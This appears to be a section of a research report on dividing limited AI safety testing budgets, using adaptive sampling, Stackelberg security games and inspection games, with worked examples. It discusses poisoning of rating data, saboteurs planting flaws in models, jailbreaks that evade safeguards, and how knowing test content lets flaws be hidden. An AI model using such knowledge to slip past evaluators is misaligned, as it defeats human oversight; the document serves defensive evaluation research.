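Suppose an evaluator has 20 weeks to test 20 models, each with a 5% chance of a flaw and the same harm if the flaw ships. As before, $k$ is 4 weeks. One week of deep testing per model would find 22% of the flaws. Now suppose a quick test takes a quarter of a week, flags 70% of flawed models and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. Screening all 20 models takes 5 weeks and flags 2.6 of them on average. If we treat that average as the actual number, each flagged model gets 5.8 weeks of deep testing, which finds 76% of the flaws in the flagged models. Screening and deep testing together find $0.70 \times 0.76$, or about 53%,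 of all flaws.

Screening more than doubles the yield because a flagged model has a 27% chance of a flaw, compared with 1.7% for a model that passed. But 30% of flawed models pass the screening test and never get a deep one, so extra deep testing of flagged models cannot raise the share of flaws found above 70%. Suppose the evaluator receives another 15 weeks. If it spends them all on deep tests of flagged models, it finds 66% of flaws. If it instead spends 5 of them on doubling the length of the screening test, and this cuts the share of flawed models that pass from 30% to 10%, it finds 80%.

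The principle of equal marginal returns also limits how long to stay with the flagged models. After about 11 weeks on each without finding anything, the evaluator would do better to start deep tests of the models that passed.

The example optimistically assumes that each miss happens independently by chance. A cheap test usually saves money by limiting how much work the model can do, which affects some models and tasks more than others. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) replays completed attempts at Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, as if each had been stopped once it cost $0.80. Success rose with spending, but very unevenly. On a separate benchmark of defensive security work, GPT-5.5 spent almost twice as much as Claude Opus 4.8 and still scored lower.

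A cheap test can also miss the same kind of flaw in every model. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) accepts that automated attacks on AI models scale better than human testers within a fixed set of threats. But it compares them to drug trials that excluded women, which could be sound and still provide no evidence about the patients they left out. If the automated tests don't cover a certain kind of flaw, all 20 models could have it and still pass.

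A test can miss rare behaviour even when it covers it. Suppose a flawed model misbehaves once in 10,000 attempts. A run of 355 trials, the size of AISI's cyber suite, would miss the flaw about 97% of the time, so a clean result would lower the estimated chance of a flaw only from 5% to 4.8%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a single result can shift belief under a given testing budget. Passing a modest-sized benchmark is strong evidence of safety for frequent harms, but Kaur found that eight evaluation suites were several orders of magnitude too small to provide such evidence for rare, catastrophic harms.

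One safeguard is to check the cheap test against some real results. PULSE, a method by Tolochinsky and colleagues for finding the best model on a benchmark, does this. It uses the pattern of scores across models to predict a model's scores on questions the model has not attempted. Those predictions can be biased, so PULSE also runs the model on randomly chosen questions and uses the prediction errors to correct the estimate. It needed up to 46% fewer model calls than a standard adaptive method to identify the best model 95% of the time.

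A safety evaluator could similarly run deep tests on a few randomly chosen models that passed the screen. It would learn slowly, because in the example only about one in 58 of those models has a flaw. But without a check like this, it cannot measure how many flaws its screen misses.

### Adjusting the allocation as results arrive

The evaluator can also change its plan partway through. In the three-model example, suppose it starts with B and finds a flaw after two weeks. If it is confident that B has no other flaws, it can spend 3.6 of the remaining 10 weeks on A and 6.4 on C. If one flaw makes others more likely, the evaluator should stay with B for longer.

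Statisticians call this kind of choice a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who has to pick among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each trial both earns something and teaches the gambler about one machine. A common solution is Thompson sampling, proposed by William Thompson in 1933. Applied to a set of test scenarios, it works like this:

1. For each scenario, the evaluator keeps a probability distribution over how often the model fails. At the start, it treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible.
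2. It draws one failure rate at random from each distribution.
3. It multiplies each draw by the harm a failure in that scenario would do, and runs the scenario with the highest product.
4. It updates that scenario's distribution, upwards after a failure and downwards after a pass.
5. It repeats from step 2 until the budget runs out.

The random draws make the evaluator explore. After ten passes in a row, a scenario's estimated failure rate averages 8%, and high draws are rare. An untried scenario averages 50%, with draws spread over the whole range, so the evaluator will often test it next. As evidence builds up, the distributions narrow and the evaluator runs more of its trials on the scenarios with the highest estimated failure rates.

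Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, tested this approach on an airline customer-service agent built on GPT-4o. They used 824 recorded trials of 70 scenarios and scored the harm of a failure from 1 (a simple lookup) to 5 (an irreversible action). Their main method added a model that predicted failures from scenario features, such as whether a payment was involved, so that results in one scenario informed the estimate for similar ones. They replayed the recorded trials 30 times under each allocation rule and compared the results with those of an oracle given every outcome in advance.

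With only 50 trials, the adaptive method found 86.1% of the harm-weighted failures that the oracle found, compared with 24.9% for uniform allocation. Much of the difference came from 24 scenarios in which the agent never failed. Uniform allocation used 34% of its trials on them, while the adaptive method used 2.8%.

A simpler rule than Thompson sampling achieved most of the gain. It usually ran the scenario with the highest product of observed failure rate and harm, and it reached 82.1%. Thompson sampling had a clearer advantage at 300 trials, with 90.1% against 82.5%. By 700 trials, when most of the recorded data had been used, every adaptive method found nearly everything, while uniform allocation found 81.2%.

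The 86.1% figure would probably not carry over to catastrophic flaws. Judging from the reported costs and failures per dollar, the agent failed in roughly four of every ten trials, so an adaptive method had plenty of early failures to learn from. The score also counts repeated failures of the same scenario, although a safety evaluator gains much less from finding the same flaw a second time. The oracle scored 250 in 50 trials, which means every trial produced a failure at the maximum harm of 5, and a handful of scenarios could have produced many of those failures.

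In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) had less variation to exploit. They estimated how many prompts in a benchmark a model handles reliably, and chose which prompt to repeat by how much another run would reduce the uncertainty. On two benchmarks of agent tasks, a version of this method that used the average of each distribution instead of a random draw needed 43–44% fewer runs than repeating every prompt equally often.

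On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, the adaptive method saved nothing at the strict threshold of 95% refusals. The model refused nearly all of the requests almost every time, so there was little reason to prefer one prompt to another. At thresholds of 80% or lower, the method could settle most prompts quickly and saved 54–84%. Catastrophic failures resemble the strict case. If nearly every trial of nearly every model ends safely, the results provide almost no information for an adaptive rule to use, and the evaluator has to rely on its prior estimates of $q$ and $L$.

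### Choosing which models to test

Other studies allocate effort across models, which is closer to the evaluator's problem. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates a "capability boundary" for each of six benchmarks. The boundary is the score that only about 2% of finished models exceed at a given level of pre-training compute. The paper then examines how few models can be tested while still locating the boundary.

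Zhang and colleagues select models using only their compute and size, before seeing any scores. They favour models that would most reduce the average uncertainty of the fitted curve relative to the cost of testing them, measured by number of parameters, and they spread the selection across small and large training runs. They checked each fitted curve against models released in the following period. About 20% of the full testing budget gave nearly the same curve as testing every model, and 5% was enough on two of the benchmarks.

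This could help a safety evaluator predict when a dangerous ability will come within reach of developers with less compute. It would do little to find an unsafe model, because Zhang and colleagues chose a boundary that exceptional models barely affect, and an evaluator looking for dangerous flaws needs to find the exceptions. The boundary stayed stable from one period to the next on four of the six benchmarks, but it kept rising in mathematics, so an evaluator would have to keep testing new models.

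*Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where human testers are the scarce resource. It uses simulated replays of 290,000 human ratings from 37 machine-translation contests, which averaged about 15 models and 570 items each. Every model first received five ratings. After that, a model's chance of being tested again was inversely proportional to its current rank, so the leader was twice as likely to be tested as the runner-up.

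The aim was to rank the best models correctly. This rule averaged 0.951 on a measure of agreement with the full ranking that gives most weight to the top places, while equal testing averaged 0.924. The rule matched a greedy oracle that had access to the true ranking. The organisers of the 2026 contest have since adopted adaptive sampling for their human ratings.

Zouhar and colleagues save effort by running few tests on weak models, which could be a mistake in a safety evaluation because a mediocre model may have poor safeguards. An evaluator could instead rank models by estimated risk, but would first have to obtain the estimates.

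They also show that the best allocation depends on what the evaluator wants to know. When the goal is to estimate scores, and errors matter more for some models than for others, they prove that effort should be proportional to the square root of each model's weight, under simplifying assumptions about the noise. With expected harm as the weight in the three-model example, A gets 3.0 weeks, B 4.7 and C 4.2. Model A gets over a week more than under the rule for finding flaws, because an estimate improves more gradually with testing than coverage does under the exponential curve.

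Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, aimed instead to minimise the largest error among a set of scores given by an AI judge. The best allocation for this goal queries each item in proportion to the variance of its scores. Since the variances are unknown at the start, they first query every item equally, then use deliberately high estimates of the variance to decide which items to query next. They report needing almost half as many queries as the closest practical alternatives.

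These methods all save money on a clearly defined task, whether finding failures, fitting a boundary, ranking models or estimating scores. None of the studies measured the risk of catastrophe across developers, so the savings are weak evidence of how much harm a safety institute would prevent by adopting the same methods.

### When the estimates are wrong

The optimal allocation in the three-model example assumes that the evaluator knows $q$ and $L$. Suppose the true chance of a flaw in A is 10% instead of the estimated 2%, and the evaluator follows its original plan. The expected remaining harm is then 8.81 units, compared with 6.99 under an equal split. The plan therefore leaves 1.82 units more harm than an equal split, although it would leave 0.27 units less if the estimates were right.

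Even a smaller error would make the equal split the better choice, since it does better once the true chance of a flaw in A exceeds about 3%. An evaluator would need reliable records of several hundred comparable models to tell a 2% rate from a 3% rate, and the industry has not produced that many.

An evaluator who is unsure of $q$ can base a fixed plan on the average of the plausible values, because expected harm in this model is proportional to $q$. If A's chance of a flaw is equally likely to be 2% or 10%, the evaluator should use 6%, which raises A's share from 1.9 weeks to 4.8. Evaluators who use the most likely value instead will tend to undertest models that are probably safe but might be much worse than they look.

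Estimates of $L$ could be wrong by far more, since nobody has observed these catastrophes. The allocation depends on the logarithm of expected harm, so small errors change it little. But if a flaw in A would cause 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, A should get 8.0 weeks. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a poor harm score could lead an adaptive method to neglect the scenarios that matter most. They add that a scenario with few trials has not been shown to be safe.

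More data does not always correct for a bad statistical model, as Kher and colleagues found in an experiment with AI judges. Two judges rated the helpfulness of 100 responses from 1 to 5, and the aim was to count the responses that a judge would rate 5 more than three-quarters of the time. The researchers simulated the ratings from each judge's own probabilities, so they knew the right answer. One of the statistical models assumed that each response had a single underlying quality, with ratings scattered around it. It could not represent one judge's ratings, which were sometimes split between the two ends of the scale.

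Adaptive sampling made this worse because it sent the most queries to the split responses, which looked the most uncertain. The model became "confidently wrong sooner", as the researchers put it. Its 90% intervals, which should contain the true answer in 90% of runs, did so in only 13–23%. A more flexible model without that assumption reached 98–100% with the same kind of sampling.

An evaluator choosing among developers could make a similar mistake. If it assumes that a developer's models are all about equally safe, a few clean results will lower its estimate of the risk from all of them, including a model built differently. It will then test that developer less and collect less of the evidence that could correct that estimate.

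A minimum allocation for each model gives some protection against wrong estimates. In the three-model example, suppose the evaluator guarantees every model 3 weeks and divides the rest by equal marginal returns. If its estimates are right, the guarantee raises the expected harm remaining from 3.77 to 3.85 units. If A's chance of a flaw is really 10%, the guarantee lowers expected harm from 8.81 to 7.63. It is therefore worthwhile if the evaluator sees even a 6% chance that it has misjudged A this badly.

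## How do security games divide a budget against an adversary?

The plan for chance failures gives Model A only 1.9 of the 12 weeks, so the evaluator has a 37% chance of finding a flaw there. That is reasonable if flaws in A are as rare as the evaluator believes, but it is a bad plan against an adversary who learns the schedule and can ensure that the model of its choice has a flaw. Such an adversary would choose A, and the expected harm would be 63 units.

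Police forces have a similar problem when they have too few patrols to cover an airport and an attacker can watch where the patrols go. Researchers have studied this problem since the 2000s with a model called the Stackelberg security game.

### Targets, payoffs and commitment

In a security game, a defender spreads a limited number of resources, such as patrols, over a set of targets. An attacker observes the defender's strategy and then attacks one target. This is called a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm moves first and its rival responds.

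Each target has four payoffs, one for each player when the defender covers the target and one for each when it doesn't. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games*, give this example of a single target:

| | Covered | Uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's payoff if attacked | 5 | −20 |
| Attacker's payoff | −10 | 30 |

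If the defender covers this target with probability $c$, the attacker expects to gain $30 - 40c$ by attacking it. The expected gain is 30 with no coverage, 10 if the defender is there half the time, and 0 if it is there three-quarters of the time. The attacker's best response is to calculate its expected gain for every target and attack the one with the highest. If several targets tie, the standard version of the game assumes that the attacker picks the one that suits the defender best. The defender can often bring this about by covering that target very slightly less.

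The payoffs depend only on which target the attacker chooses and whether the defender covers it, so the defender's strategy can be reduced to one coverage probability per target. This greatly reduces computation, since there are about 17 trillion ways to assign 10 patrols to 100 targets but only 100 coverage probabilities.

The defender also commits to its strategy, meaning that it chooses first and does not change its choice. Committing to a single action can be disastrous, like announcing "rock" before a game of rock, paper, scissors. Committing to a set of probabilities never makes the defender worse off in equilibrium, and it can help. In *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, Pita, Jain and colleagues (2009) describe a small game in which the first player earns 2 if both players move at once. If the first player commits beforehand to using its two options equally often,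 the other player's best response changes and the first player earns 3.5.

### Why a predictable schedule fails

Suppose the evaluator has one team, which can test only one of the three models in each round of releases but always finds a flaw if there is one. If the team always tests A, the adversary uses B and causes 50 units of harm. If the team rotates through A, B and C in a known order, the adversary waits for a round when A isn't tested and causes 100 units.

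Choosing at random helps only if the evaluator picks the right probabilities. With equal chances for each model, A goes untested two-thirds of the time, so an attack on it causes 66.7 units on average, which is worse than always testing A. The best choice is to test A with probability two-thirds, B with probability one-third, and C never. An attack then causes 33.3 units on average through A or B, and 20 through C. Knowing these probabilities doesn't help the adversary, because it still cannot tell which model the evaluator will test next.

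AI evaluators would struggle to keep the result of the draw secret. A developer finds out when the evaluator asks for access, and everyone else finds out if the evaluator publishes a report. Random selection therefore protects only against an adversary who has to act before learning the result, such as someone who tampers with training data months before the release.

### Raising coverage until targets are equally attractive

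Kiekintveld and colleagues devised a simple way to find the best probabilities, which they named ORIGAMI (Optimizing Resources in Games using Maximal Indifference). It starts with the target that attracts the attacker most and raises coverage there until another target is equally attractive. For the evaluator with one team, it works as follows:

1. Rank the targets by what the attacker would gain from each with no coverage. Here that is 100 for A, 50 for B and 20 for C.
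2. Raise coverage of the top target until the attacker would gain no more there than from the next one. Testing A half the time brings it down to 50, level with B.
3. Raise coverage of A and B together, keeping them level, until they reach the next target. To bring both down to 20, the evaluator would have to cover A with probability 80% and B with probability 60%, which would take 1.4 teams.
4. If there are not enough resources to reach the next target, divide what remains so that the current targets stay level. The evaluator has half a team left. It adds one-sixth to A and one-third to B, which brings them to 67% and 33%.

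The process also stops if some target reaches 100% coverage, because the defender can then do nothing more to make that target less attractive.

If $v$ is the attacker's expected gain from each of the levelled targets, the coverage that a target $t$ needs is

$$c_t = \frac{U^u_t - v}{U^u_t - U^c_t},$$

where $U^u_t$ and $U^c_t$ are the attacker's payoffs from that target without and with coverage. For A these are 100 and 0, and $v$ is 33.3, which gives 67%.

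No other division would do better. Coverage of C would be wasted, since the attacker already prefers A and B. Moving coverage from A to B would make A more attractive, and the attacker would go there.

The ORIGAMI algorithm sets coverage using only the attacker's payoffs, provided that coverage always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. An evaluator using it would have to estimate what an adversary wants, which may differ from what the evaluator fears most. For example, a thief might prefer a model that helps with fraud to one that could cause a disaster.

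An evaluator with a few dozen models could compute the allocation in a spreadsheet. In a single trial, the ORIGAMI algorithm solved a game with a million targets and 10,000 resources in about an hour and a half. The best earlier method for general Stackelberg games ran out of memory at around 20 targets.

### The three-model example with an adversary

In the running example, the evaluator can divide its 12 weeks as it likes, and coverage follows the exponential curve. Assume also that the game is zero-sum, so the adversary gains exactly what the evaluator loses. If the adversary chooses model $i$, the expected loss is $L_i e^{-x_i/k}$. The evaluator wants to make the largest of these losses as small as possible:

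$$\text{minimise} \quad \max_i \; L_i\, e^{-x_i/k} \qquad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i = 12, \quad x_i \ge 0.$$

The same procedure works here. The evaluator starts with A, the most harmful model, and after 2.8 weeks has brought its expected loss from 100 down to 50, level with B. Another 3.7 weeks on each of A and B brings both down to 20, level with C. That leaves 1.9 weeks, which the evaluator splits equally among the three. The algebra confirms the result:

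$$v^3 = 100 \times 50 \times 20 \times e^{-3} \approx 4{,}979, \qquad v \approx 17.1.$$

| Model | Weeks | Coverage | Loss if attacked | Loss if attacked, equal split | Loss if attacked, plan for chance failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.1 | 83% | 17.1 | 36.8 | 62.9 |
| B | 4.3 | 66% | 17.1 | 18.4 | 12.6 |
| C | 0.6 | 15% | 17.1 | 7.4 | 6.3 |

The adversary can cause an expected loss of 17.1 units whichever model it attacks. Under an equal split, it would attack A and cause an expected loss of 36.8 units. Both losses are much larger than the 3.77 units left under the plan for chance failures, because that figure was an average for a setting where most models have no flaw, whereas here the adversary makes sure that there is one.

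This is why the probability of a flaw, $q$, has dropped out. Model A had a low $q$ because its careful developer seldom introduced flaws by accident. If an adversary can put a flaw in any model it likes, the chance of a flaw in the chosen model is 1, so the evaluator has to set aside what it knows about which developers are careful. The evaluator would reach the same plan by applying the rule for chance failures with the same $q$ for every model, as long as $k$ is also the same.

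Setup time also has the opposite effect when the evaluator faces an adversary. If preparing to test a model takes a week, an evaluator facing chance failures should skip A, but one facing an adversary should skip C, the least harmful model, and spend its remaining 10 weeks on A and B. That limits the loss from either A or B to 20.3, so the adversary has no reason to prefer C, which would cause a loss of 20.

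In this version, the evaluator doesn't need to randomise how it divides its weeks. If it tossed a coin and spent all 12 weeks on either A or B, an attack on A would cause an average loss of 52.5 units, compared with 22.3 if it spent six weeks on each. Splitting the time works better because the first weeks on a model achieve the most. The evaluator can even publish how many weeks each model gets. But it has to keep the content of the tests unpredictable, since an adversary who knew the exact tests could hide a flaw that none of them would detect.

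### The evidence from Los Angeles airport

In August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes), a program based on security games, to choose where to place vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport. That November they also began using it to assign dog patrols to the eight terminals. Similar programs have scheduled US air marshals since 2009 and Coast Guard patrols in Boston since 2011, according to An and Tambe (2012).

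Pita and colleagues explain that the payoffs for each road depend on how much damage an attacker could do by that route and on the officers' chance of catching the attacker there, which is lower in heavy traffic. The game is not zero-sum, because even a captured attacker may gain publicity. It also allows for several types of attacker, from petty criminals to well-financed terrorists, each with its own payoffs and estimated probability.

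ARMOR calculates the best probability for each combination of sites, then uses those probabilities to draw a schedule at random. With two checkpoints and three possible sites, it might choose the two most valuable sites 70% of the time and each of the other pairs 15% of the time. Officers can override the schedule, but the program warns them if they force a choice with a very low probability or forbid one with a very high probability.

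In *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (2010), Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, some of whom had helped build ARMOR, assembled the evidence that it worked. In the most striking result, calculated with the model itself, three dog units scheduled by ARMOR outperformed six that patrolled terminals at random with equal probability. On one Friday, the expected payoff to the police was 1.37 with ARMOR's three units and −1.47 with the six. But these calculations use the same payoffs and the same perfectly rational attacker that ARMOR used to choose the schedule, so ARMOR was bound to do at least as well as random patrols with the same number of units. They show how much weighted randomisation could gain if the model is right.

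Experiments with people tested some of those assumptions. Participants played attackers trying to take gold defended by pirates, and earned money according to their success. ARMOR's schedules beat uniform randomisation in every condition, whether the players had full information about the defence or none. This is better evidence because people chose the attacks, although they were not terrorists and the experimenters told them the payoffs.

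The operational record is weaker. In January 2009, officers at ARMOR's checkpoints found firearms in seven stops, including one with more than 20 guns, and made five arrests. Taylor and colleagues call this encouraging but not conclusive. They have no comparable figures from before ARMOR, when the police ran one checkpoint a day and left it in place all day. A larger security budget had since let the police run several checkpoints and move them during the day. More checkpoints would probably have found more guns under any schedule, and the people carrying guns may not have been planning to attack the airport.

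Senior airport police praised ARMOR, outside security experts from Israel judged it a key part of the airport's defences, and officers chose not to modify its schedules. Nobody could measure deterrence, since that would mean counting attacks that never happened. The clearest improvement was that ARMOR replaced a fixed, repeating sequence of checkpoints, which an observant attacker could have learned. Any random schedule would have removed that weakness, so ARMOR's weighting accounts only for the further gain.

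Taylor and colleagues also checked whether errors in the payoffs would change the schedule. They multiplied all the police's losses from successful attacks by four, and the schedule hardly changed. This is an easy test to pass, because multiplying every $L$ by four in the three-model example would change nothing, since only the relative sizes of the losses matter. Doubling the harm from C alone, however, would raise its share from 0.6 weeks to 2.5. The researchers acknowledge that arbitrary changes to the payoffs can change the best schedule arbitrarily.

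### A proposal for AI oversight

*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, by Cheol Woo Kim, Davin Choo, Tzeh Yuan Neoh and Milind Tambe, proposes using these games to oversee AI. Tambe helped develop ARMOR. The paper appeared in 2026 in a conference track for new ideas. It reports no experiments and does not solve a game for any real or hypothetical case.

Kim and colleagues suggest three uses for security games, one of which is protecting training data. Developers pay people to rate a model's answers and then train the model on the ratings, so a dishonest rater could deliberately corrupt it. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research finding that corrupting just 1–5% of the ratings can noticeably change a model's behaviour. They propose that the developer commit to a randomised plan for auditing the ratings, with more checks where corruption would do the most damage.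 Another use is deciding which of a company's models should handle which tasks after release, given that attackers may look for tasks assigned to weaker models.

Their proposal for evaluation comes closest to the problem of dividing a testing budget. An auditing organisation has a limited pool of reviewers, which may include human experts, weaker language models and teams of AI agents. The targets are areas of use such as coding, medicine and law. A model might make mistakes more often in coding, for instance, but its rarer mistakes in medicine might do more harm. The game determines how much reviewing each area gets, and the reviewers then look for problems using red-teaming and similar methods. The organisation could repeat the process throughout the model's deployment.

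Extending this proposal to divide effort among developers is harder because an evaluator needs the second developer's consent to move two weeks of work there from the first. An auditing organisation needs no such consent to move a reviewer from coding to medicine. The basic game also has only one defender, whereas a large developer may deal with several evaluators.

Kim and colleagues name several problems that researchers would have to solve first, including how to set payoffs that reflect rare but very large harms rather than average error. This problem is also serious in the three-model example. If a flaw in A would cause 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, the adversarial plan would give A almost all 12 weeks, whereas the rule for chance failures gave it only 8. The adversarial rule therefore depends even more on an estimate of harm that nobody can check against experience.

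Reviewers also differ in ways that the standard game does not capture. Kiekintveld and colleagues extended it to resources with different abilities, such as air marshals who can reach only certain flights, but their version counts any flight with a marshal as covered. A human expert, a language model and an automated test each miss different kinds of flaw, and ten copies of the same language model may all miss the same one. Kim and colleagues point out that there is no unified way to represent such differences in the game.

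Compound tasks are hard to fit into a security game because the game requires a list of separate targets. An AI agent asked to research a medicine might search the web, write code to analyse the results and then give advice. If a failure comes from how these steps combine, a reviewer assigned only to coding or only to medicine could miss it.

Finally, the evaluator has to learn how attackers behave from limited data, such as records of attempts to get around a model's safeguards. These records include only the attempts that someone noticed, so they may be a poor guide to skilled attackers. Both models and attackers also keep changing.

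Kim and colleagues argue that security games' record in physical security makes them promising for AI. They cite deployments such as ARMOR and savings of more than $100 million for the US government. The savings are a good reason to take the method seriously, but they don't show that it would find more flaws in AI models. Airport police could list all eight of their terminals, while the possible failures of an AI model are open-ended.

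### Who would the attacker be?

Kim and colleagues use the adversary to represent either an attacker who exploits lightly checked areas or uncertainty about where failures will occur. The two interpretations can lead to very different plans. In the three-model example, A gets 7.1 weeks against an adversary who can choose where the flaw will be, but only 1.9 weeks when flaws arise by chance with the estimated probabilities. The comparison of coding with medicine also relies partly on how often the model makes mistakes, which matters for chance failures but not when an attacker can cause a failure at will.

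One possible adversary is a misuser, such as a criminal who wants help with a cyber attack and picks the model that evaluators have tested least. This person chooses among models, as the game requires, but usually has to rely on flaws that already exist. If the misuser doesn't know which models have flaws, the expected gain from model $i$ is $q_i L_i e^{-x_i/k}$, which includes $q$ again. The evaluator should make this gain equal across the models, and the plan for chance failures already does so, at 1.26 units each. A misuser who can try every model and use the most harmful remaining flaw also changes the plan little, because two flaws will seldom survive at once. So misusers alone don't justify increasing the time spent on A from 1.9 weeks to 7.1.

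The answer changes if almost every model has a weakness that a determined misuser can find. Kim and colleagues note that safety training does not eliminate jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. If $q$ is close to 1 for all three models, the misuser's best target depends only on harm and testing, and the adversarial plan is right. Even then, the formula assumes that finding a flaw removes the danger. A developer that fixes one jailbreak may leave others, so the coverage figures would be too high.

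A developer hiding a flaw fits the game less well. It knows that the flaw is there, so $q$ is 1 for its own model, but it cannot move the flaw to a competitor's. Each developer decides whether to hide something by weighing the profit from an early release against the chance and consequences of being caught. If three separate companies own A, B and C, making the models equally attractive has no particular benefit, because nobody is choosing among them. The developer also wants profit rather than harm, so the game is not zero-sum. An inspection game, in which the developer chooses whether to comply, describes this situation better. The security game would apply mainly within a company that was about to release several models and could choose which to cut corners on.

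Security games apply most literally to a saboteur who can plant a flaw in any one of several developers' models. A contractor that rates answers for all of them might be able to do this. The saboteur would have to act before release and would prefer a model that could do great harm and received little testing. Corrupting public data that every developer uses would be a different case, because the flaw could appear in all the models at once.

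Without evidence of such a saboteur, the game works best as a worst-case assumption. If one of the three models has a flaw and the evaluator does not trust any estimate of which one, the adversarial plan guarantees an expected loss of at most 17.1 units wherever the flaw is, and no other division of the 12 weeks offers a lower guarantee. This holds even if nobody intends harm, or if real attackers see less of the allocation than the game supposes or choose badly. Kim and colleagues defend assuming a strong attacker in a similar way, arguing that an auditing policy that withstands partial leaks will probably hold up in milder conditions too. The drawback of the adversarial plan is that the evaluator must spend 7.1 weeks on A even if it has good evidence that A's developer is careful.

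## Can the threat of evaluation change what developers do?

The prospect of testing can also reduce harm, because a developer that expects an evaluator to check its model may do safety work that it would otherwise skip. In the three-model example, suppose this prospect led all three developers to halve the probability of a flaw. The plan for chance failures would then leave 1.89 units of expected harm instead of 3.77. The evaluator would need 8.3 weeks beyond its original 12 to achieve the same reduction through testing alone.

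The developer in this section is strategic, meaning that it adjusts its safety work to the evaluation it expects. It wants profit and has no wish to cause harm. Game theorists have studied the relationship between inspectors and those they inspect since the 1960s, when they began analysing arms control. They have since applied these models, called inspection games, to accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance, as Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir describe in their survey *Inspection games*.

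### The inspection game

In the basic game, a developer chooses whether to do some piece of safety work, and an evaluator chooses whether to audit. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes the same game between citizens who may commit a crime and inspectors who may check on them. The version below adds the chance that an audit misses the violation.

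Suppose skipping the work saves the developer 5 units. An audit detects skipped work 80% of the time, and the developer then pays a penalty of 50 units. Each audit costs the evaluator 2 units, and catching a violation is worth 10 units to the evaluator.

| | Evaluator audits | Evaluator does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer skips the work | Developer −35, evaluator 6 | Developer 5, evaluator 0 |
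| Developer does the work | Developer 0, evaluator −2 | Developer 0, evaluator 0 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the evaluator always audits, the developer does the work. Auditing is then a waste, so the evaluator stops. The developer then starts skipping the work, and the evaluator wants to audit again. The only equilibrium is mixed, meaning each side chooses at random, with probabilities that make the other side's two options equally good.

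Let $g$ be the gain from skipping the work, $d$ the probability that an audit detects it, $F$ the penalty and $a$ the probability of an audit. The developer's expected gain from skipping is $g - adF$, which is zero when

$$a^* = \frac{g}{dF} = \frac{5}{0.8 \times 50} = 0.125.$$

Let $c$ be the cost of an audit, $r$ the value of catching a violation and $s$ the probability that the developer skips the work. The evaluator's expected gain from auditing is $sdr - c$, which is zero when

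$$s^* = \frac{c}{dr} = \frac{2}{0.8 \times 10} = 0.25.$$

Each side's rate depends on the other side's payoffs. The evaluator audits 12.5% of the time because that rate makes the developer indifferent between complying and skipping the work. The evaluator's own costs don't enter the formula. If the evaluator audited more, every developer would comply and it would want to cut back, and if it audited less, every developer would skip the work and it would want to audit more.

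Doubling the penalty to 100 halves the audit rate to 6.25%, but developers still skip the work 25% of the time, so the evaluator benefits only by running fewer audits.

Ishikawa and Fontanari try to recover the common-sense result that higher penalties reduce crime. They simulate limited numbers of citizens and inspectors who copy peers with higher payoffs, until everyone in each group behaves alike. Crime tends to die out when penalties are either very high or barely above the gain from crime, while penalties in between work worst. When inspectors are very rare compared with citizens, the penalty makes no difference. In that case, if crime starts below the level that makes inspection worthwhile, the inspectors stop inspecting and crime spreads to all citizens.

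These simulations are a poor guide to AI, where a few developers face a few institutes and neither group learns mainly by copying. But the danger that audits will be abandoned is plausible. If an evaluator's audits deter every developer, they will find no violations, and a finance ministry may conclude that the audits are a waste of money.

The paradox also depends on the evaluator being free to cut back on audits. If it commits to auditing slightly more than 12.5% of the time, as the defender in a security game commits to a strategy, every developer in the example will do the work. A law that fixes the schedule, such as Illinois's requirement for annual audits, is one way to commit.

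### How much auditing deters a developer

With a committed evaluator, a developer does the work if the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain from skipping it:

$$a \times d \times F \ge g.$$

Smaller penalties require a higher audit probability. With a penalty of 10 instead of 50, the probability must reach 62.5%. If the penalty is below 6.25, even a guaranteed audit is not enough.

Deterrence depends only on the product of the audit probability and the detection probability, so an evaluator can run shallower audits more often without weakening it. In the three-model example, 80% coverage takes 6.4 weeks of testing. With a week of setup and an audit probability of 12.5%, the evaluator spends an average of 0.93 weeks per developer. If it instead tests for 2.5 weeks, which gives 46% coverage, and audits 22% of the time, the expected penalty is the same but the average falls to 0.75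 weeks. An evaluator that wants to deter developers can therefore do better with more frequent, shallower tests than it would choose if it only wanted to find as much as possible in the models it had.

However, this calculation assumes that the test detects skipped work. Most safety evaluations look for flaws, and a developer can skip safety work without creating one. Suppose that skipping raises the probability of a flaw in Model A from 2% to 10%. Even if the evaluator always audits and finds 80% of flaws, skipping raises the chance of a penalty by only 6.4 percentage points. With a penalty of 50, skipping adds 3.2 units to the developer's expected penalty but saves 5, so the developer skips the work. The penalty would have to exceed about 78 to deter the developer, or 625 if the evaluator audited only one time in eight.

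Auditing the safety work directly avoids this problem. An embedded evaluator may be able to tell whether a team ran its planned tests, regardless of how the model turned out. This access could make a modest penalty effective, although a developer can also do safety work superficially.

### Spreading audits or concentrating them

Suppose an evaluator faces ten developers and can afford one audit in each round of releases. As before, a developer gains 5 units by skipping the work, an audit has an 80% chance of detecting this, and the penalty is 50 units. If the evaluator picks one developer at random, each has a 10% chance of being audited, so the expected penalty for skipping the work is 4 units. All ten developers skip it because that is less than the 5 units they gain.

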